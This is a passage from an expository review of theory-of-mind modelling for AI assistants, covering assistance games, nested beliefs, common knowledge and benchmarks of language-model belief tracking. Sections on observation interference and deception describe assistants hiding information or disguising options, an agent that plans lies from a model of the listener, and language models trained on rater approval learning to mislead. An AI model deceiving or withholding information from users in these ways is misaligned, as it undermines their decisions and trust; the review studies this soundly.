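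Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if each goal has signals that no other goal uses and the human loses no reward by sending one. They proved that in such games this one round of reasoning is enough to give an optimal pair of policies. Their algorithm first checks whether a game is action-separable, and the computation grows only with the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

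Ana's walk to the drawer does not qualify, because she thinks both the keys and the charger are there. Going straight to the drawer is her best move for either goal, and a detour to signal which one she wants would add steps. Lazarski and Fisac leave games in which one action fits several goals to future work.

Some researchers object that people may not be signalling at all. Lazarski and Fisac answer that a robot that looks for signals responds more to what people do, so it gives them more control over the result even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block task, though, it makes more mistakes when people don't signal. Suppose three in four people want B, as the robot initially assumes. A robot that takes moves at face value always builds B, so it is wrong 25% of the time. The robot that looks for signals is wrong in 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%, of cases with people who choose at random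 between equally good moves, but it is never wrong with people who signal. It therefore does better overall if more than a third of people signal.

### What a shared prior assumes

In a standard assistance game, both players know the starting probabilities of the goals and states. The human sees everything the robot sees, so for any way of interpreting her moves, she can calculate the robot's credence at every step. The robot can then assume that she is never wrong about what it believes.

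This is a strong assumption about nested beliefs, and it is easy to overlook. To meet it, Ana would have to know how likely the assistant considered each of her goals this morning, what it has observed since and how it draws conclusions. The card-sorting study uses a second-order learner because teachers lose track of much simpler beliefs than these.

The assumption does little harm in the block task, where the signals are the same whatever credence the robot starts with, as long as the robot rules out neither shape. Someone who misjudged that credence would still choose the right move. In a game where the best signal depends on the starting credence, the same mistake could lead them to choose a move that the robot misreads.

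### When a helpful assistant hides something

When the human and the assistant see different parts of the world, even an assistant with exactly the right goal may have a reason to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) says that an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information.

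In their main example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Some versions don't work with the other software on the computer. The assistant knows which, but the person doesn't, and the assistant can only remove entries from the list before the person picks one. It does best by removing the incompatible versions. Every optimal pair of policies in this game has the assistant hide something, and the person can take the list at face value.

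This seems to contradict a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions. As a policy, removing the entries gives the person information, because if they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell from the short list which versions work. They couldn't tell this from the full list.

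With this definition, they proved that every partially observable assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. The proof starts with any optimal pair and replaces the assistant's policy with a more informative one. The person can ignore the additional information and act as before, so the result is no worse. The assistant still need not show the person everything, since the shortened list counts as not interfering.

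Whether hiding something misleads Ana therefore depends on what she believes about the assistant. Suppose it puts two stale tins of tea out of sight. If she knows that it hides stale tea, she can conclude that the remaining tins are fresh. If she doesn't, she may think she has run out of her favourite and buy more. To predict how she will react, the assistant must represent whether she knows about this habit.

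Emmons and colleagues found two further reasons to interfere: to learn what the person prefers, and to help a person who makes mistakes. For the first, an assistant could disguise one of two similar computers as a different type, watch which one the person picks and use that choice in later decisions. In their example of the second, one option is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary leaves out the amount.

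With the summary, the person always compares an expected 4 with 0. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, they earn an average of 3.93, compared with 3.86 with the manual, because the manual sometimes shows them that little is at stake, and they then choose wrongly more often. The summary's advantage is under 2% and comes entirely from how the softmax rule treats small differences. The calculation leaves out the length of the manual, which seems the more likely reason for a real person to prefer the summary.

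Being able to talk removes much of the assistant's need to interfere. If it can send the person free and unlimited messages, at least one optimal pair of policies never has it interfere just to pass on what it knows. If messages can go both ways, it also doesn't need to disguise choices to learn the person's preferences. Emmons and colleagues warn that real messages take time and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. In their simulations of a person choosing among five products, the assistant gained more from hiding products when it had more knowledge that the person lacked, but hiding too many wasted what the person knew.

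### The case for a shallow model

The strongest evidence that an assistant can do well without nested beliefs comes from AssistanceZero, the Minecraft building assistant. In the formal game, the human's policy depends only on the building's state and the goal, not on any belief about the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this with an earlier result that some optimal human policy has this form. However, Lazarski and Fisac say that the human's best policy generally depends on the robot's credences too.

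Sixteen people built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, without knowing how the assistants differed. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human player. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero removed others. It had learned to treat a correction as evidence about the goal without explicitly modeling what the participants thought it believed.

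An accurate model of how people act mattered more. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models of the human player. Models that planned almost perfectly built houses much faster than people do, predicted people's actions poorly, and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of real players. Letting the imitation model remember earlier moves made its predictions more accurate. Half of the recordings it learned from showed people playing with a human helper, so it may have learned some of the ways people react to help.

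The game leaves out most of what makes Ana's case difficult. Both players could see the whole building site, so nobody had a false belief about it, and the assistant had no private information to hide or reveal. The study shows that a shallow model can be enough when only the goal is uncertain.

People's own limits also restrict how much depth is useful. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) reports that children and adults have difficulty with second-order reasoning in games. With step-by-step training, a clear visual presentation and prompts to think about the opponent, participants in her group's experiments made the best decision in more than 90% of cases. Eye tracking suggested that most of them still reasoned forwards as far as they could, rather than backwards from the end of the game as textbooks recommend. Brooks and Szafir's review of earlier research adds that people tend to reason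 at the first order and go higher when they recognise a clever opponent. Second-order reasoning brings some benefit in competitive games, and higher orders bring less and less.

An assistant needs to reason only one order above the person it is helping. If Ana thinks about what the assistant believes, the assistant needs second-order beliefs to predict her. It would need third-order beliefs only if she also thought about what it believes about her beliefs. People find that hard even in simple games, so the extra computation would rarely be worthwhile. But much of the evidence for this difficulty comes from competitive games, and people might reason differently with a helper they have known for years.

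For most household tasks, the assistant can use first-order beliefs by default and add second-order beliefs in recognisable situations, such as when Ana is teaching it or may be relying on its silence. It can limit the computation as the card-sorting learner did, by tracking a few second-order possibilities without solving the full planning problem.

### What common knowledge adds

Some joint actions would require common knowledge, which goes beyond any finite order of belief. A fact is common knowledge between Ana and the assistant if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In a Kripke model, the fact must be true in every world reached by a chain of their arrows of any length. If the assistant limits the order of belief, it checks only chains up to a fixed length.

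Suppose Ana is bringing guests to dinner in the garden and the assistant is bringing the food. It starts to rain where she is, so she sends the message "Let's eat inside." Messages sometimes get lost, and the worst outcome is for the guests and the food to end up in different places. When the message arrives, the assistant knows the new plan, but Ana doesn't know that it knows. If it confirms and the confirmation arrives, Ana knows that the assistant knows the plan, but the assistant doesn't know that she knows this. Each further message that arrives adds one order of knowledge, but its sender doesn't know that it arrived.

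No number of confirmations can guarantee that they end up in the same place if they change the plan. Imagine a rule that does guarantee it, under which both go inside once n messages have arrived:

1. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, and so must go inside even if it gets lost.
2. The rule guarantees that they stay together, so the other one must also go inside without having received it.
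3. Therefore n − 1 messages are enough. The same argument then applies to n − 2, and so on down to none.

The rule would make them eat inside even on dry evenings when nobody had sent a message. An assistant that tracks only the first few orders of belief would miss this problem, because a few confirmations are enough to establish every belief it can represent.

Talking face to face avoids the difficulty. If Ana tells the assistant the plan in person, and each can see that the other is paying attention, that one exchange makes the plan common knowledge. A program can also store such a fact once, as Lorini's belief bases do with their common ground, instead of writing out each order of belief.

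An assistant that maximises expected reward can usually do without the guarantee. Suppose messages arrive 99% of the time, eating inside together is one unit better than getting wet, and ending up apart is ten units worse. If Ana goes inside after sending the message and the assistant goes inside if the message arrives, they gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 units on average.

Theorists often assume common knowledge without any such exchange. For example, assistance games assume a shared prior, and game theory assumes common knowledge that all the players are rational. Verbrugge notes that people often don't act as the assumption about rationality predicts.

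### The same model can serve to deceive

An assistant that can predict what Ana will believe can also work out how to mislead her. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) defines deception as intending to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal. The paper argues that a deceiver needs a model of the other person's mind to plan what that person will conclude.

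They built such an agent in Jason, the language also used for the household belief store. In their example, a car dealer thinks a car is unsafe, and a customer will want to buy it if he believes it is safe. The dealer simulates what the customer would conclude from each possible answer and finds that "it is safe" leads to a sale. He then estimates his chance of success from the customer's trust, his own skill at reading that trust and his confidence in his model of the customer. With each at 0.8, the chance is about 0.51. A reckless dealer lies if the chance is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75, so only the reckless dealer lies in this case.

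A helpful assistant simulates Ana's reaction in the same way when it works out whether telling her about the bowl will correct her mistake, but its goal is different from the dealer's. An assistance game removes the dealer's motive by giving both players the same reward. An assistant that shares the person's goal could still create a false belief for that person's benefit, as in the example of the disguised computers. Shvo and colleagues' robot also used its model of people's beliefs to keep a secret from Eve, by closing a door so that she would not overhear it.

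An assistant that never considers how Ana interprets its silence can still mislead her unintentionally, so leaving out the model would not make it honest. Emmons and colleagues also cite experiments in which training language models to please human raters taught them to mislead people, even though nobody had given the models a separate record of what the raters believed.

An explicit model would also let a developer forbid any action that the assistant expects to raise Ana's credence in something it considers false, and inspect its predictions afterwards to see whether it obeyed. This rule would prohibit the disguised computers but allow the assistant to put away stale tea when Ana knows that it does so. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they withhold information and let users override them. These measures would not stop a developer who wanted the assistant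 to deceive, and the rule is only as reliable as the assistant's predictions of what people will believe.

Honest statements can also produce false beliefs. In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, a customer who distrusts the dealer believes the opposite of whatever he says. If the dealer truthfully says the car is unsafe, the customer concludes it is safe and wants to buy it. Most distrustful people would probably ignore the dealer, so the model exaggerates the effect. But if Ana no longer trusts what the assistant says, bringing her the keys will help her more than telling her where they are.

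## Do language models need an explicit representation of the user's beliefs?

Developers now build many assistants around a large language model, which reads a description of what has happened and produces the next words or actions. Such an assistant may never write down what Ana believes.

Some researchers think a language model doesn't need an explicit representation of the user's beliefs, because a capable model already tracks them in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Others think the model needs an outside structure that records who believes what. The model has usually read the whole story, so it may answer using facts the person doesn't know, as three-year-olds do when asked where Maxi will look for his chocolate. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) calls this mistake "perspective leakage".

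### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers look for beliefs in a model's activations by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict one property from those numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 probing experiment with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers probed the attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and found that the models represented a character's belief separately from the true state of the world. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes could also separate true from false beliefs in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that accepts video.

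A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the 2024 study also tested steering, which means changing the activations along the direction that the probe has found. Steering changed the models' answers, even on tasks that the probe had not been trained on, so the representation does affect behaviour. The models' representation of the true state was fairly stable, but their representation of other people's beliefs shifted with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should have made no difference. An assistant with this weakness might change its estimate of what Ana believes because somebody phrased a message differently.

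*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025) used steering to raise the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 32.5% to 46.7% on 1,000 questions about beliefs. Guessing would have scored 50% if each question offered two answers, as questions in this test set usually do. *CoSToM* (2026) trains a model's earlier layers until their activations match the correct mental states.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how a model, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, reaches the right answer on a false-belief test. One group of attention heads in the middle layers detects that a representation no longer matches the world, and a second group in later layers retrieves the answer. The first group responds to outdated photographs as well as false beliefs. If somebody photographs Ana's keys in the drawer and then moves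 them, the photograph is outdated in the same way as her belief that they are still there. The model may therefore pass the test without any mechanism specific to minds, although the paper leaves open whether it also has one.

A general mismatch detector is good enough for an assistant if it works reliably. It would handle the simple case in which Ana misses the move, but these experiments don't show whether it would also handle what Ben thinks Ana thinks, or a credence of 0.3 that she is wrong.

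### One story, four outside records

Developers have tried several ways to keep the record outside the model. A short story with Ben in it is enough to compare them:

| Step | Where the keys are | Ana thinks | Ben thinks | Ben thinks Ana thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana puts her keys in the drawer while Ben watches | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| 2. Ana leaves | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
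| 3. Ben moves the keys to the bowl | bowl | drawer | bowl | drawer |
| 4. Ana returns, says she needs her keys and walks to the drawer | bowl | drawer | bowl | drawer |

**Nested simulators.** Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi (2025), in *BeliefNest*, give each mind its own copy of the world, built in a separate part of a Minecraft game. The assistant's copy contains an Ana and a Ben, each of whom can have a further copy, and so on. At every step, the program does the following in each copy:

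1. It works out what each person there can see.
2. It updates that person's beliefs about visible things and leaves the rest unchanged.
3. It passes the result to the copy one level down.

When Ben moves the keys, they also move in the copy that holds his beliefs. Ana is out of the room, so the keys stay in the drawer in the copy that holds Ben's view of her beliefs. To predict what she will do, the program stops updating the copy that holds her beliefs and gives the Ana in it the task of fetching the keys. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a description of that copy and writes a short program to control her. The description places the keys in the drawer, so their true location can't affect the prediction.

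Sagara and colleagues acted out three versions of the Sally and Anne story, and BeliefNest gave the right answer each time. In one version, Sally secretly watched the move, like Ana in the doorway. The observer didn't know she had watched, so it should have wrongly predicted that she would look in the old place, and it did. They also tried the ice-cream story. They report that John expects Mary to go to the van's new location, which they call the expected result. But in the story as they describe it, John doesn't know that Mary has heard about the move, so he should expect her to go to the old location. Either they mixed up the two labels or the program was wrong. They don't report success rates or compare BeliefNest with other methods.

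In *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a small language model writes out a belief trace, which states after each step of the story where, for example, Ben thinks Ana thinks the keys are. A second model, the verifier, scores every step. To train the verifier, the researchers generated 20,000 stories, had GPT-4o-mini write traces for them, and labelled each step right or wrong with a program that runs dynamic epistemic logic. When the system answers a question, it relies on the trained verifier and does not run the logic program.

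Suppose the small model writes three traces for the story above. One keeps "drawer" throughout. The other two switch to "bowl" at step 3, as if Ana had been watching. The verifier's lowest step score is 0.8 for the first trace and 0.2 and 0.3 for the others. DEL-ToM adds up these lowest scores for each answer, getting 0.8 for "drawer" and 0.5 for "bowl", so it answers "drawer". A majority vote would have chosen "bowl". Wu and colleagues found that majority voting did not become more accurate when they generated more traces, probably because a model that makes this mistake once tends to repeat it.

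**Bayesian models built to order.** Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate inverse planning, so that nobody has to write a model of the person for each new situation. Suppose the question is whether Ana thinks her keys are in the drawer or the bowl. AutoToM proceeds as follows:

1. A language model lists the observable facts, actions and remarks in order.
2. It proposes the smallest model that could answer the question, using only the last step of the story. Here the model might contain what Ana saw and what she believes.
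3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable and estimates the probabilities that link them, such as how likely Ana is to walk to the drawer if she thinks her keys are there.
4. The program combines these by Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable, such as her goal, or an earlier step of the story, and tries again.

To decide whether an addition is worthwhile, AutoToM calculates the model's utility,

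U = −H − α|M|,

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty, |M| is the number of hidden variables and α is a small charge for each. If the first model gives the drawer and the bowl a probability of 0.5 each, H is 0.693. With α at 0.02 and two hidden variables, U is −0.733. Suppose that adding Ana's goal allows AutoToM to use her walk as evidence, and the probability of the drawer rises to 0.9. H falls to 0.325 and U rises to −0.385, so AutoToM keeps the new variable.

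**Reconstruction of the user's mind.** UserHarness keeps a record very similar to the table above. Each step records the state of the world, what each person can observe, what they then believe, and what they do given their belief and goal. Their action changes the world, and the next step begins. The updates follow fixed rules. People learn about changes they observe and keep their old beliefs about the rest. A message changes only its recipients' beliefs. People who watch something together can each assume that the others saw it.

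UserHarness then treats every possible answer as a claim and rejects the ones that conflict with the record. It rejects "Ana will look in the bowl" because she would have to know about a move she didn't see. The language model translates the story into the record and checks the result, but it can't freely replace an answer the rules produced.

### Does the gain last as models improve?

AutoToM and UserHarness were both tested on five of the same sets of questions. ToMi contains short false-belief stories, BigToM contains everyday stories in which something changes unnoticed, and Hi-ToM asks about beliefs up to the fourth order. MMToM-QA is about a person searching a home for an object, and MuMA-ToM is about several people and their intentions towards one another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

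| Test | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 alone | UserHarness with GPT-5.4 | UserHarness, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 | 79.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 97.7 | 6.8 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 75.5 | 48.7 | 97.8 | 91.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 95.9 | 93.7 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 | 72.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 75.6 |

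AutoToM's gain is large, but Zhang and colleagues built it only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. UserHarness gives better evidence about stronger models, since it raised GPT-5.4's score by 23 points. Of the models tested without UserHarness, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored highest, at 78.4%, and it reached 94.7% with UserHarness. Claude Opus with UserHarness had the highest score, 95.9%, but Qian and colleagues did not test the Claude and Gemini models without it. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

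DEL-ToM has been tried only on small models. On Hi-ToM, it raised the accuracy of the largest, Qwen3-8B, from 60.4% to 87.0%. On a set of false-belief stories handwritten by Michal Kosinski, the same model improved only from 84.8% to 88.8%. This may partly be because the verifier's training stories came from the program that generates the Hi-ToM stories. For most of the Hi-ToM results, Wu and colleagues also report the best of four ways of combining the step scores, which favours their method. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on where the object really was fell from 96.5% to 80.0%.

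Qian and colleagues also tested a version of UserHarness that used only hand-written rules, with no language model. On ToMi and Hi-ToM, this version did practically as well as the one with GPT-5.4. It failed almost completely on BigToM, where the stories are worded more freely, but its average was still higher than that of GPT-5.4 alone. They refined the rules on the test questions, though without seeing the answers. They conclude that tailored rules may be able to solve some of these tests, which may therefore overestimate a model's theory of mind.

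Much of the gain may therefore come from rules that fit how a test's stories are written. In Hi-ToM, by convention, listeners believe a claim if they left the room before the speaker did. A program can apply this rule perfectly, but Ana decides whom to believe in other ways. Some of the low starting scores also look suspicious. Qwen3-14B on its own got 6.2% on ToMi, far below what guessing should achieve, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format.

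Even so, keeping the record outside the model seems to matter. Qian and colleagues also tried just telling the models to organise their reasoning around what the person observes, believes and wants. This raised GPT-5.4's average to 77.7%, but lowered that of the smaller Qwen3-8B from 51.9% to 37.8%. When the researchers let models override the record's answers, accuracy fell because many of the answers the models rejected were correct.

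### When the user says what they believe

In most of these tests, the false belief belongs to a character in a story, but an assistant's user may state a false belief directly. If Ana says, "I believe my keys are in the drawer. Do I believe that they are in the drawer?", the right answer is yes, even though the keys are in the bowl. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) presents KaBLE, a test with questions like this. It tests whether models can confirm a user's own belief, the beliefs of people named James and Mary, and what one person knows about another's knowledge, using both true and false statements.

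An assistant that answers "No, they are in the bowl" has corrected the fact but lost track of Ana's belief. It needs to keep track of both, because it can predict her next move only if it remembers what she said. A record with a separate entry for her beliefs solves this, as long as the program that processes her remark puts it in the right entry. The models in KaBLE's first round date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

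Users more often reveal a false belief through what they ask for than by stating it. The coding agents in the BASIS study had to infer the programmer's mistaken belief, and they rarely noticed and adapted to faulty instructions. An external record of the programmer's beliefs would not have helped unless something had first prompted the agents to consider those beliefs.

### Knowing a belief and acting on it

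A model can represent something correctly and still fail to use it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that six models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same gap for beliefs. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated home, usually with two or three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent knows which cabinet an object belongs in, but only another agent can get to it. The agents succeed if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, each answers a question about what another agent knows. The researchers accepted a task only if agents who were told everything could complete it.

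The table shows results for four of the seven models, as a percentage of all attempts.

| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: belief question right | Hard: task completed | Hard: belief question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the hard tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but the seven models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report beliefs that they can't use. But the hard tasks were modelled mainly on tasks that such models had already failed, so low scores were to be expected. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at reporting beliefs. The percentages also imply that each set of results covers only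 40 of the 150 tasks in the set. The results still show that a model's answers about beliefs are a poor guide to how well it will act.

The researchers read through 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In eight, an agent did the physical job but never made sure the teammate who needed to know had been told. An assistant that moves Ana's keys and says nothing makes the same mistake. In seven of the failures, an agent held back a fact until its partner had acted on a wrong guess. None of the agents had an external record of beliefs, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped.

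*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. It includes 590 simulated home scenes, 390 of which involve a false belief. In one, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David puts it in the refrigerator, and Alice comes back and looks around. A model watches a video of the scene and writes down six things in order: what it perceives, what it and the person believe, what it wants, what it intends, what it decides and which actions it takes. In this example, it should open the refrigerator and bring Alice the apple.

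| Who or what chose the actions | Share of the expected actions (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing actions directly | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, with ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, with the six steps | 2.91 |
| A 7-billion-parameter model trained on such scenes | 15.40 |
| People | 26.26 |

Writing down beliefs and goals first more than tripled GPT-4o's score, but the score remained very low. The scoring counts only actions that match a list written in advance, so a different but equally helpful plan gets little credit. This is probably why even people scored only 26%. Some of the trained model's advantage must come from having learned which actions the researchers expected, because its training scenes had the same kind of lists.

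### Training the model to keep its own list

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, combine the two positions. They train a language model to write down several possible goals or beliefs, each with a probability, while it watches a person. They need no records of what people were really thinking, because the reward depends on how well the guesses explain the person's behaviour:

R = Σ qᵢ log(P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

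Here mᵢ is a guess about the person's mind and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. P(mᵢ) is how plausible the guess was before the model observed the actions, and P(actions | mᵢ) is how likely those actions are if the guess is true. The first sum rewards guesses that explain the actions, and the second rewards the model for not settling on one guess too early.

Suppose Ana walks to the drawer, and wanting the keys explains this as well as wanting the charger does, with a product of 0.45 for each. If the model puts all its probability on the keys, the reward is log 0.45, or −0.80. If it splits the probability equally between the two, the reward is −0.80 + 0.69 = −0.11. In general, the reward is highest when the probabilities match those that Bayes' rule would give to the guesses on the list. The model thus learns to produce the result of inverse planning without running the calculation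 each time.

In simulated household tasks, a separate planner used the list to decide how to help. The figures show how much faster the person finished:

| Model that inferred the goals | Speedup (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, after MindZero training | 19.1 |
| The same, allowed only one guess | 10.3 |

Keeping several guesses accounts for almost half of the trained model's speedup. In a simpler game on a grid, MindZero made the person up to 24.5% faster, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup because their guesses about the goal kept changing. An assistant has to keep up with the person, so the large models had to answer without extended reasoning, and the researchers left AutoToM out of these tests because it was too slow.

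Twelve people also did four household tasks with each assistant. MindZero made them 19.7% faster and Gemini-3-Flash 23.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small trained model can therefore do about as well as a much larger one, but the large model did well without special training. Both assistants had to infer only what the person wanted, so the results support keeping an explicit list of possible goals but don't support keeping a record of false beliefs. Zhang and colleagues say that MindZero can't yet represent what people think about one another.

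*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses an explicit record only during training. One model receives a simulated user's state of mind and writes suitable replies, and a second model learns from these replies without receiving that state. If this works well, the trained assistant will respond as though it knew what Ana believes, but it will have no explicit record of her beliefs that she can read.

### A record that people can read and correct

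A readable record may be useful even if it doesn't make the assistant more accurate. As with a separate store for each person, a developer can look up why the assistant interrupted Ana. Ana can also correct the record. If she says she was watching through the doorway when the keys moved, a system like UserHarness can work out what follows from that, including what she will do next.

A defender of the first position could answer that Ana can ask a language model what it thinks she believes, and correct it. This will often be enough. But the EnactToM results are a reason for caution, because what a model does may not match what it reports about beliefs. Its answer may sound plausible but have little to do with why it spoke up. A written record has the same weakness if the model only writes it alongside its decision. The record explains the assistant's behaviour only if the assistant has to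 act on it, as MindZero's planner acts on the listed goals.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built this requirement into a neural network that learns from people's movements instead of text. Simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places to go, for example to eat or attend a class, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. From a pedestrian's earlier routes, the network estimates their preferences and which places they think are open. It must then predict the destination using only these estimates and the current route. A researcher can change one estimate and see how the prediction changes.

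When Doering and colleagues marked the true destination as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the network usually gave that destination a lower probability. When they replaced a pedestrian's preferences with those of somebody looking for food, the prediction shifted towards places to eat. For combinations of false beliefs absent from its training data, the network predicted the right destination 51.9% of the time when given the whole route. A similar network that also learned to estimate beliefs and preferences, but didn't have to base its prediction on those estimates, was right 43.6% of the time.

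The part of the network that represents beliefs did little for accuracy, however. On the ordinary tests, a version without it came within one percentage point of the full network's accuracy at predicting destinations. The main contribution of this part is that people can edit it, but they would find many mistakes. It scored 33 on a scale where 100 means finding every false belief and raising no false alarms. Training it also required the pedestrians' true beliefs, which are available in a simulator but not in a real home.

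Steering also lets researchers change how a language model handles somebody's beliefs, without a separate record of them. But researchers need access to the model's activations, and they change a long list of numbers that Ana could not read. Zhang and colleagues say that the models AutoToM builds let users examine how it reached an answer. The errors they list include irrelevant guesses, poor probability estimates and missing variables, all of which somebody could spot in the written model. They did not test whether users do spot them, and neither did the UserHarness or pedestrian network studies.
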